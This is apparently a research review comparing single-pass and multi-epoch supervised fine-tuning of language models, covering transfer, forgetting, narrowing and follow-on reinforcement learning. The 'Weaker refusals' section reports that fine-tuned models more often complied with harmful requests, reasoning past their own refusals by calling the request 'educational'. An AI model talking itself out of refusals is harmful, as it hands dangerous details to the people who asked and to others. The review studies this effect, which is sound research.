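Experiments on much simpler networks provide some evidence that a small dataset can speed up learning by itself. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on artificial tasks such as sparse parity. In one version, each input is a list of 20 values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of six of them. The network has to learn which six. In part of the study, every update used the whole dataset, so a network trained on each example once per update regardless of the dataset's size. A network trained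 on 16,384 examples learned the task in 1,500 updates, while one trained on all of the roughly one million possible inputs needed more than 2,000.

Liu and colleagues attribute the speed-up to chance imbalances in small samples, which make some layers grow faster than others. Small datasets with random labels gave a similar speed-up. Adjusting the initial weights or the learning rates of individual layers removed much of the difference between small and large datasets.

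The networks in this study were tiny and started from random weights, so it isn't direct evidence about fine-tuning language models. But if something similar happens in them, better tuning might let a single pass catch up, since Kopiczko and colleagues tuned only one overall learning rate for each model.

### The 640-step comparison

Ren and colleagues found the same advantage with a larger model, larger batches and a narrower dataset. The table compares the results of their three 640-step runs, which trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long mathematics solutions.

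| Test | 2,500 examples, 8 epochs, batch 32 | 20,000 examples, 1 epoch, batch 32 | 20,000 examples, 8 epochs, batch 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 61.7% | 48.0% | 66.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 94.9% | 92.9% | 95.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 51.7% | 45.4% | 55.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 59.9% | 46.8% | 63.3% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 63.4% | 59.8% | 68.9% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 72.6% | 75.2% | 72.8% |

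Repetition scored nearly 14 points higher than the single pass on AIME24 and 13 points higher on GPQA-Diamond. When Ren and colleagues repeated their default run (last column) with three random seeds, AIME24 scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the gap on that benchmark is unlikely to be due to chance. The single pass did better only on HaluEval. The advantage of repetition extended beyond mathematics, as eight passes over a small set of mathematics problems improved coding and science more than one pass over a set eight times as large.

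Extra data still helped, as the last column shows. With training held at eight epochs and 640 steps, going from 2,500 examples to 20,000 raised AIME24 by another 4.3 points and improved every other score in the table at least slightly. Ren and colleagues credit the greater diversity of the data. The larger batches may have helped too, since they made each update less noisy and let the model process eight times as many examples in total. More data also helped in Kopiczko and colleagues' runs with the Qwen3-8B teacher. At 16 epochs, going from 400 examples to 1,600 raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%, although it also quadrupled the number of updates. For long reasoning data, it seems sensible to plan for several epochs first and then use as many examples as the remaining compute allows.

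*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports similar results for models that were fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and receives rewards for good answers. With the same computing budget for fine-tuning, models trained for one epoch on more data typically scored visibly lower than models trained for a few epochs on less, and they still scored lower after reinforcement learning. However, the model that scored best after fine-tuning was typically not the best after reinforcement learning. Scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in final scores, so a developer who plans a further stage should be cautious about choosing the number of epochs from those scores alone.

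### Fresh examples on business tasks

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* recommends the opposite. O'Neill and his colleagues found that validation loss rose beyond about two epochs on 5,000 examples, and then tested whether more data would make longer training worthwhile. They fine-tuned the two 8B models with LoRA on 10,000 and 15,000 examples for one, two or four epochs, using three of their four customer tasks: leasing, security and docs.

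Training on 10,000 examples instead of making more passes over 5,000 lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. A typical comparison would be between one epoch on 10,000 examples and two epochs on 5,000, so that both models process the same number. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. These 18 comparisons are weaker evidence against repetition because the larger set must have come with extra updates, as none of the tested epoch counts gives equal totals for 10,000 and 15,000 examples.

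On the larger datasets, too, the four-epoch run had a higher validation loss than the best shorter run in all 12 combinations of model, task and dataset. In five of the six pairs of model and task, the lowest loss came from training for two epochs on 15,000 examples. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that developers should add new examples and train for about two epochs.

### How far the results conflict

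Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how they measure performance. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that validation loss rose with repetition, so a developer who judged their models by loss would have chosen few epochs too.

The studies' findings on answer quality might still conflict, but the business-task follow-up scored each new model on only 50 examples of its task, too few to settle this. If a model passes 70% of 50 examples, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, which could easily hide a useful improvement or a serious decline. The task scores did sometimes peak at four epochs. Instruction-following declined more clearly, with IFEval scores falling between one and four epochs in ten of the 12 combinations, by 0.15 on average. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the repeated set gave the better IFEval score.

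The data probably matter too. The largest benefit of repetition that Kopiczko and colleagues measured was that models finished more of their answers. Answers in the leasing task average about 200 tokens, and a model that can already finish answers that short can't gain this benefit. Answer length doesn't explain the loss results, though, because new examples also gave lower loss than repetition on docs, where answers average about 3,000 tokens.

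Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, provides a more useful test by counting solved problems and keeping the number of updates equal. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base with LoRA on correct mathematics solutions that the same model had written. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. When prompted to reason before answering, the first copy solved 95.4% of held-out problems and the second solved 94.6%. The model had solved 94.7% before fine-tuning, so neither copy had much room to improve. Repetition had no visible advantage when the model could already write and finish this kind of solution.

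Fresh examples worked better than repeated ones when the model had to learn something new. Sheikh tested this with multiplication of five-digit numbers in base 7, which the untrained model got right only 0.2% of the time. After equal numbers of updates, the copy trained on repeated solutions solved 37.9% of new problems, and the copy that saw each solution once solved 66.3%. This is a single artificial task, but it shows that the choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation. Repetition seems to work best when fine-tuning draws out an ability the model already has, and fresh examples when the model has to acquire one. Many business tasks probably involve both, such as when a model has to learn a customer's own rules and apply them with writing skills it already has.

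### What happens in the next round of training

Models with similar scores at the end of training can also differ after further training. Sheikh trained the two mathematics models' LoRA weights for one more epoch on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The model that had seen each solution once kept its accuracy, at 94.8%, while the one trained on repeated solutions fell from 95.4% to 86.0%. In another test, with only 20 updates but three times the learning rate, the model trained on repeated solutions fell to 59.3% and the other stayed at 94.7%.

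A third model was trained on the same 579 problems about eight times, but with a different correct solution each time, and it kept its accuracy through both tests. The damage therefore came from repeating the same texts, not from having few problems. It also depended on the number of repetitions. Checkpoints saved after about one and three passes lost little accuracy in the harsher test, while a model trained for five passes lost 9.5 points.

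The effect went in the same direction when Sheikh repeated the experiment with new problems and starting weights, but its size varied almost fivefold. After the harsher test, five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the ability was not gone. Merging the LoRA weights into the original model and training a new set prevented the loss in the one-epoch stage, but in the harsher test the repeated model still lost 9.4 points more than the single-pass one.

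## Why one epoch can understate how well training transfers

Many researchers believe that supervised fine-tuning mostly teaches a model its training examples, while reinforcement learning teaches skills that carry over to new tasks. Some of the evidence comes from short fine-tuning runs on long reasoning. Ren and colleagues repeated such a run and then trained for longer. After one epoch on mathematics, their model had improved little in other subjects, but after eight epochs it was much better at coding and science.

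### The case against supervised fine-tuning

The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to move by compass directions and was tested on relative ones, such as "left".

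Chu and colleagues gave every model some supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute for each. In the text version of the card game, success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with further fine-tuning. In the text version of navigation, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with further fine-tuning.

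Scores under the new rule got worse as fine-tuning went on, so stopping too early can't explain these results. The training data is a likelier cause. Every example used the same rule, so a model could score well without using the part of the prompt that stated the rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes the failure to these fixed prompts, and reports that fine-tuning on varied prompts with written reasoning can match or beat reinforcement learning.

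Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a more realistic test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on correct solutions that the larger Qwen3-32B had written for 47,000 mathematics problems, and separately trained the same base model on those problems with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning lasted 1.5 epochs at a batch size of 512, or about 138 steps, close to the 140 steps of the reinforcement learning run.

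| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned, 1.5 epochs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

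Fine-tuning on mathematics improved science and planning, but coding and instruction-following got worse. The HaluEval score of 2.3% is hard to interpret, because guessing on yes-or-no questions should score about 50%. The grading program probably found few usable answers.

Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 existing reasoning models. They divided each model's average relative change on other tests by its relative gain in mathematics. On tests that need little reasoning, this ratio was negative for all nine supervised models in their main comparison and positive for four of the five trained with reinforcement learning. The fifth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8 on a percentage scale. LIMO-32B, a supervised model from a project that used up to 15 epochs, scored −6.7. The models differ in data and starting point, so the audit can't isolate the effect of training length, but in this pair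 the supervised model did no worse than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

### One epoch and eight epochs on the same problems

Ren and colleagues trained the same base model as Huan and colleagues on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions from Qwen3-32B. A checking program removed solutions with wrong final answers. In a first run of one epoch, accuracy on AIME24 rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but LiveCodeBench rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. GPQA-Diamond ended at 44.6%, a gain of at most three points, since the paper gives the base model's score as 44.1% in its main results and 41.8% in its appendix. IFEval fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. These results broadly matched the earlier finding of weak or negative transfer.

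After eight epochs, the model's score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval. The next table shows its scores during the eight-epoch run, averaged over three random seeds. The base model's GPQA score comes from the appendix.

| Epochs completed | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Average GPQA answer, in tokens |
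|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| ½ | 39.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 1 | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 2 | 55.3% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 8 | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

Ren and colleagues call this pattern "dip-and-recovery". Of the checkpoints they tested, the worst came after 20 steps, a quarter of the way through the first epoch. By the end of that epoch, coding and science scores were already slightly above the base model's level, while instruction-following needed between two and four epochs to reach that level. A test after one epoch therefore measures the model partway through its recovery. The final scores in the table had standard deviations of less than two points across seeds, far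 smaller than the gains in coding and science.

Letting the learning rate fall within a single epoch did not help. The short run finished at 44.6% on GPQA-Diamond and 54.3% on IFEval, slightly below the 46.1% and 58.2% of the one-epoch checkpoint from the longer run. A single pass of 640 steps, which added updates without repeating data, also helped little.

### From long answers to checked answers

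Ren and colleagues explain the pattern by the order in which the model learns features of the training solutions. It first copies their length and surface style. After 20 steps, the average GPQA answer was 23 times as long as before training, and answers to IFEval's fairly simple instructions averaged 28,300 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768. The model wrote phrases typical of careful reasoning but often made no progress.

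On one geometry problem, for example, the model trained for half an epoch derived an equation it couldn't solve. It repeatedly wrote that it was stuck but never switched to a simpler method, and it ran out of tokens. The model trained for eight epochs made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, but then solved it a second way, compared the results, and found and corrected the mistake.

Ren and colleagues looked for this change across many answers by counting phrases associated with backtracking, such as "wait" and "let me recalculate", and with checking, such as "verify". Wrong GPQA answers contained about 27 backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens after one epoch and about 10 after eight. On LiveCodeBench after one epoch, correct answers had about 10 checking phrases per 1,000 tokens and wrong ones about 6. These counts are consistent with the model wandering less and checking more usefully,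 but they are indirect evidence, because a model can write "let me verify" without verifying anything, and correct answers tend to come from easier problems.

Kopiczko and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation, that longer training mainly teaches a model to finish its answers. This probably accounts for part of the recovery from the dip but not the gain over the base model. The base model's GPQA answers averaged 1,000 tokens, so no more than about 3% of them could have reached the limit.

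The model might also have improved just by learning the expected answer format. Ren and colleagues tested this indirectly by removing the long reasoning from every training example, leaving only the short final solution. Eight epochs on this data raised GPQA-Diamond to 48.3% and LiveCodeBench to 40.3%, well below the scores with full reasoning. Most of the transfer in these subjects therefore seems to have come from practice at long reasoning. The reasoning was unnecessary for following instructions, since the model trained on short solutions scored 71.7% on IFEval, against 68.9% for the one trained on full reasoning.

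The subject of the reasoning mattered less than one might expect. Ren and colleagues also trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Countdown takes a lot of trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge, yet after this training the model's scores rose to 41.7% on AIME24 and 53.0% on GPQA-Diamond.

### Response length as a sign of progress

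Ren and colleagues propose response length as a rough sign of the stage a model has reached, because answers suddenly grow longer and then shrink as scores recover. Length can be more informative than the number of epochs. When they trained a model for two epochs at a fifth of the usual learning rate, its IFEval answers still averaged 20,600 tokens and it scored only 41.6%, so it was still in the dip despite the second epoch.

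*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that could already reason at length before fine-tuning. The model's recovery depended strongly on training time and on how long its answers became. To judge whether training had gone far enough, the project measured the share of held-out answers cut off at the length limit.

Long answers indicate that a model has not recovered, but they don't predict that it will recover with more training. After one epoch, GPQA answers averaged 25,600 tokens for Qwen3-4B and 28,700 for Qwen3-1.7B. Over the next seven epochs, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 23.9% to 37.9%, while Qwen3-1.7B's rose only from 6.2% to 9.4%. Short answers don't prove that training succeeded, because a model trained on short, poor solutions also writes short answers.

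### When the recovery is weak or missing

Poor solutions largely prevented the recovery. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems with human-written solutions, many of which were brief and some of which had missing steps. The model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5% to 6.5% after half an epoch and reached only 20.4% after eight epochs. Its IFEval score ended at 52.8%, and its AIME24 score hardly changed. The short solutions from Qwen3-32B caused almost no dip and improved most scores, so brevity alone was not the problem.

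The starting model mattered as well. The table compares scores before and after eight epochs on the long mathematics solutions.

| Base model | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1% → 7.0% | 14.3% → 9.4% | 35.0% → 33.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.6% → 24.4% | 14.6% → 37.9% | 49.2% → 47.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1% → 31.0% | 37.5% → 48.5% | 54.8% → 56.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.5% → 55.1% | 41.8% → 63.3% | 64.2% → 68.9% |
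| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.6% → 45.1% | 28.6% → 55.6% | 49.0% → 52.9% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 17.6% → 26.0% | 20.9% → 41.4% | 51.1% → 46.9% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 7.8% → 43.8% | 31.6% → 50.2% | 55.2% → 42.3% |
| Gemma3-27B | 4.7% → 21.5% | 8.2% → 50.3% | 36.2% → 38.5% |

The 1.7B model's gains were marginal or negative on most benchmarks, including mathematics. Ren and colleagues say this of every benchmark, but in their full results the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. On one number problem, the model found the right candidates early and then repeated the same check dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

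In the other models, science scores always improved, and coding scores nearly always improved by a useful amount. Some of the largest gains are probably inflated. Gemma3-27B started at 8.2% on GPQA-Diamond, well below chance, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. Learning to give one would raise its score even if its reasoning didn't improve. Instruction-following was much less reliable. It ended below the base model's level in four of the eight models, and Granite lost 13 points. The full recovery of Qwen3-14B is therefore weak evidence that another model will still follow instructions.

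Changing the training data made less difference, provided the reasoning was good. When Qwen3-14B was trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, its scores dipped and recovered in the same way, finishing at 56.9% on LiveCodeBench and 57.9% on GPQA-Diamond. When 20,480 coding examples replaced the mathematics data, the AIME24 score rose from 14.7% to 60.3%. The LiveCodeBench score dipped in that run even though the model was training on code, falling to 16.2% after half an epoch before climbing to 66.9%.

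### Weaker refusals

The same training made the models more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave them 300 such requests from the HEx-PHI test and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B fully complied and how often it appeared to talk itself into answering.

| Model | Complied with harmful request | Talked itself into answering |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.0% | 6.3% |
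| Eight epochs, short solutions only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Eight epochs, full reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The two fine-tuned models were trained on the same problems and final solutions, so the long reasoning accounts for most of the increase in compliance. The base model often refused in one sentence. After training on full reasoning, the model would give a warning, reason that the request could serve "educational purposes", and then supply the harmful details. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including its own refusals.

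The compliance figures are stronger evidence than the self-persuasion figures, because a reply counted as self-persuasion if its reasoning contained more than two phrases from a fixed list, which is more likely when the reasoning is longer. Stopping training early may not avoid the problem, since compliance averaged 44.8% across the saved checkpoints of the full-reasoning run, more than twice the base model's rate.

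### How much of the earlier evidence this explains

If a model shows no transfer after one epoch, a researcher can conclude only that training hasn't produced it yet. To conclude that supervised fine-tuning can't produce it, the researcher would need to train a capable base model on good solutions until its scores settled. A flat result is more informative when answer lengths have also stopped falling. Longer training can still do harm, and Ren and colleagues' harshest 16-epoch run eventually lost much of its gains.

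Short training probably explains only part of what Huan and colleagues found. Their dataset was much larger than Ren and colleagues', so in 1.5 epochs their model processed about 70,500 examples, as many as Ren and colleagues' model had processed after nearly three and a half epochs. Huan and colleagues' run lasted 138 steps, which falls between the first and second epochs of Ren and colleagues' run. By that point, Ren and colleagues' model was above its base model in coding and scored around 60% on IFEval, whereas Huan and colleagues' model was below its base in coding and scored 42.3% on IFEval. Differences in data, learning-rate schedule or grading may account for the gap. Continuing Huan and colleagues' run would be the most direct test of whether their model would have recovered.

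This explanation fits the results of Chu and colleagues less well, because their models had no long reasoning to learn from and got worse with more training. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule when it started from a heavily fine-tuned checkpoint. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that early checkpoints make better starting points for reinforcement learning. The best number of epochs for a finished model may therefore be too many for one that will go through another stage of training.

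Ren and colleagues' results also do not show that supervised fine-tuning is better than reinforcement learning. In their comparison, which used the same problems and number of updates for both methods, fine-tuning scored 66.0% on AIME24 and reinforcement learning scored at most 19.7%. But Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with reinforcement learning from the same base model, so the 19.7% probably came from a weak run. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the reward design and that they did not match total computation.

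Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning draws on many attempts at each problem, while supervised datasets are often much smaller. When they gave both methods the same budget of attempted solutions, supervised fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning, and with a careful mix of data sources it generalised better. They found that larger datasets included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and that these rarer solutions helped on new tasks. This suggests that collecting several different solutions to each problem would allow longer training without repeating the same texts. Doing so also prevented later losses of accuracy in Sheikh's experiments.

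## When extra epochs narrow the model

Ren and colleagues' model was better at coding and science after eight epochs on mathematics than it was before fine-tuning. But in two other studies, with up to 32 epochs of training, scores outside the training domain peaked early, often after two to four epochs, then fell while performance on the trained task kept improving. These results disagree less when training is measured in updates instead of epochs.

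### How an update damages other abilities

The fine-tuning loss measures error only on the fine-tuning examples. If a mathematics dataset contains no French, an update that damages the model's French doesn't raise the loss, so training doesn't correct it. Such updates are likely because a model uses the same weights for many tasks.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, work out when a single update does harm. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new examples, meaning a list of how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. Let g_old be the same list for questions that the model already answers correctly. Training moves the weights by −η × g_new, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on the old questions then changes by about:

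`change in old loss = −η (g_old · g_new)`

The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the products. If the total is negative, the update that helps the new examples makes the old answers worse.

In a model with two weights, if g_new is (2, 1), g_old is (−1, 1) and η is 0.1, the update lowers the new loss by 0.5 and raises the old loss by 0.1. The old loss rises only because of the change to the first weight, where the two gradients have opposite signs. The change to the second weight lowers both losses.

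Yang and colleagues trained five models on questions the models had answered wrongly, then retested them on questions they had answered correctly. Some of the correctly answered questions had gradients that conflicted with the training. The researchers compared the third of these with the strongest conflict to the third with the weakest. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and test, the models forgot at least three times as many answers in the strong-conflict group as in the weak-conflict group. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B forgot 36.0% of the answers in the strong-conflict group and 0.9% in the weak-conflict group.

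That model learned 127 new answers and forgot 193 old ones. When the researchers froze every weight on which the two gradients disagreed, it learned 189 and forgot none. This result supports the account of how forgetting happens, but freezing the weights is less useful as a remedy, because finding the conflicting ones requires the old questions.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to produce words that never appear in the new data. Raising the probability of the correct token lowers that of every other token, so each update makes an absent word less likely and none reverses this. The gradients involved are tiny, but Adam, the usual optimiser, turns small gradients that always point the same way into full-sized steps. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained six models on Korean text and froze the output weights with the smallest gradients, which belong mostly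 to tokens that are rare in that text. In five of the models, this reduced forgetting by 31–51% without slowing learning.

Forgetting worked differently when the new text was familiar. Han and colleagues also trained two English-language models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions. Freezing the output weights removed less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers inside the network removed 28% in one model and 40% in the other, but also reduced learning by 4–6%. In ordinary English fine-tuning, much of the forgetting seems to come from changes to weights that the old and new tasks share. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) supports this view with evidence from one 3-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning on science questions disrupted that model's existing circuits more than reinforcement learning did.

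*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered general-capability scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. Such losses depend heavily on the learning rate. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) kept most of the gain on a new task with little forgetting by lowering the learning rate and batch size.

### Thirty-two epochs of mathematics

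In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch to control every stage of training. Their epoch experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters, trained first on 160 billion tokens of educational web text and then on another 50 billion tokens that were mostly mathematics. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 mathematics problems for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 epochs, with a separate run and a complete learning-rate schedule for each length.

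In-domain scores, from two sets of mathematics problems, rose with more epochs and levelled off at around eight. Out-of-domain scores, from tests covering short computer programs, logic puzzles, tables and commonsense questions, peaked at two to four epochs and then declined. Qi and colleagues take this as support for the common choice of about three epochs. Three epochs is a reasonable compromise for a developer who cares about both kinds of test, but one who needs only mathematics would do better with eight.

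The model overfitted if judged by its out-of-domain scores. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), however, uses "overfitting" only for worse results on new examples of the kind the model was trained on. The model did not overfit by that definition, because it never got worse at new mathematics problems.

The out-of-domain decline is hard to interpret because the scores were so low. In another of Qi and colleagues' comparisons, a fine-tuned model with the same pretraining averaged 23.8% on the four tests. Two of the tests have only two or three possible answers, so a model that guessed on those and got every question wrong on the other two would average about 21%. When scores are this close to guessing, a fall of a few points could come from less readable answers as easily as from worse reasoning.

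Qi and colleagues then gave each fine-tuned model the same amount of reinforcement learning on other mathematics problems. The longer a model had been fine-tuned, the less it improved. They suggest that a model that has memorised its examples has little left to gain, but it may also have become harder to change. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that over-trained models were over-confident in their token choices. During reinforcement learning they had larger gradients than moderately trained models, yet their weights changed less and their rewards improved less. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* likewise reports that extra epochs often kept raising the scores measured after fine-tuning while reducing the gains from later reinforcement learning.

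### Fresh examples can narrow a model too

To separate the effect of repetition from that of the amount of training, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned for a single epoch on between 50,000 and 400,000 examples. As the dataset grew, in-domain scores rose steadily, but out-of-domain scores fluctuated and sometimes fell. Later reinforcement learning again produced smaller gains. Repetition is therefore not the only cause of narrowing. This fits the mechanism, since training on a new mathematics problem does no more to preserve the model's other abilities than training on a repeated one. Kopiczko and colleagues found that, over the same number of updates, models lost more general knowledge when trained on new examples than on repeated ones.

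The single-epoch control can't show how much of the later decline comes from repetition, because its largest run stops about where the out-of-domain peak ends. That run's one epoch on 400,000 examples takes as many steps as four epochs on 100,000. Matching the steps of the 32-epoch run would have taken 3.2 million different examples.

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to specialist models of DNA, RNA and proteins, then fine-tuned them on written reasoning for 1 to 32 epochs. In the DNA task, the model had to work out which disease a genetic variant causes, and the out-of-domain test used molecular pathways absent from training. The smaller model's in-domain accuracy rose from about 68% after one epoch to 90% after 16. Its out-of-domain accuracy peaked at about 73% after two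 to four epochs and was back to 68% after 32. The larger model followed the same pattern. In the RNA task, out-of-domain accuracy fell roughly 18 points from its peak.

Fesser and colleagues conclude that adding data is safer than adding epochs, because out-of-domain scores in the protein task did not collapse when they trained for one epoch on 4,000 to 20,000 examples. But every run in their epoch experiment used 20,000 examples, so the largest of these one-epoch runs is the same as the shortest run in that experiment. Because they didn't test fresh data at the amount of training where repetition did harm, their results don't show that fresh data would have avoided the decline.

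They also divided eight passes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Out-of-domain accuracy was generally best with one to three epochs of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning for the remaining passes. In the DNA task, it reached about 78%, compared with 71% for the smaller Qwen model when all eight passes were fine-tuning. These better results took more computation, because a pass of reinforcement learning requires more than a pass of fine-tuning.

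### Why the results differ from Ren and colleagues'

An epoch is a very different amount of training in these three studies.

| | Qi and colleagues | Fesser and colleagues, DNA task | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1B, trained from scratch | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
| Different examples | 100,000 | about 1,000 | 20,480 |
| Out-of-domain peak | 2–4 epochs | 2–4 epochs | 8 epochs or later |
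| Examples processed by then | 200,000–400,000 | about 2,000–4,000 | at least 163,840 |

At a batch size of 128, one epoch in Qi and colleagues' experiment takes 782 steps, more than the 640 in Ren and colleagues' entire eight-epoch run. Ren and colleagues also trained for 16 epochs with the same kind of schedule, and scores on most tests held steady or kept improving. That run processed about 328,000 examples, still within the range where Qi and colleagues' out-of-domain scores peaked, so it may have stopped before a decline set in. Measured in tokens, however, it may have been longer than Qi and colleagues' run, because Ren and colleagues allowed solutions of up to 16,384 tokens, while Qi and colleagues cut off each example at 2,048.

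The amount of training can't explain the biology results, because the decline began after only a few thousand examples. Model size is at best a partial explanation. Larger models gained more in Ren and colleagues' runs, but even their Qwen3-4B was still improving at science after several epochs of mathematics, while Fesser and colleagues' 4B model was getting worse at unfamiliar biology. The two projects seem to have used different versions of the model, and Ren and colleagues' version had more room to improve because it started from a very low score.

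Training on short solutions doesn't necessarily weaken a model's other skills. Ren and colleagues trained three models, with 8, 14 and 20 billion parameters, for eight epochs on mathematics solutions without the long reasoning. All three finished above their starting scores in coding, science and broad knowledge. These were final scores, so the models may have peaked earlier. Fesser and colleagues' models declined even though their training examples included written reasoning.

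Poor solutions largely prevented a recovery in Ren and colleagues' runs. They are a less likely cause of the decline in EvoLM, because Qi and colleagues used a specialist mathematics model to write the solutions and discarded problems on which several models' answers did not agree.

The amount of pretraining probably matters more. The Qwen3 models were pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, about 170 times as many as Qi and colleagues' model. If long reasoning data mainly draws out abilities that a model already has, a 1B model with little pretraining has few to draw out. Yet the biology models were also Qwen3 models, so extensive pretraining isn't enough to prevent narrowing.

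Fesser and colleagues offer a better explanation for their own results. A new problem in mathematics or coding often has the same underlying structure as the training problems, whereas a new disease or species may involve a different biological process. The habit of checking an answer is useful in both mathematics and chemistry, but knowledge of one molecular pathway may not help with another and can mislead. For EvoLM, the most likely causes are the weak starting model and the long training run. Each study varied some of these factors separately in its own set-up, but none ran a controlled comparison with the others' models and data, so this is a judgment about which explanation fits best.

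### A trace of the training subject

Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, even when the text is unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared activations before and after fine-tuning in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They averaged the difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and translated it into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When they added the difference back while the model was writing a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

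In tests on 33 narrowly trained models, an AI agent that could see these traces and ask each model five questions identified the broad subject of training for 91% of them. An agent without the traces identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by favouring that subject in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that carried the trace with the corresponding part from the original model. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested, so the trace had been reducing it. Loss on ordinary web text fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the trace had made their predictions on that text worse. In the Gemma model, loss on web text rose slightly, about as much as after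 unrelated replacements. They attribute this to a larger overall shift in Gemma's activations, which made any replacement disruptive.

The experiment did not vary the number of epochs. Training on fewer documents weakened the trace, but the models also learned less of the intended content. The result is therefore evidence that uniform data can narrow a model, but only indirect evidence about repetition.

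Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the trace. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents that taught false facts, such as wrong baking advice, with between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even the smallest addition weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, most noticeably the Llama model.

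### Replay and the figure of 64 repetitions

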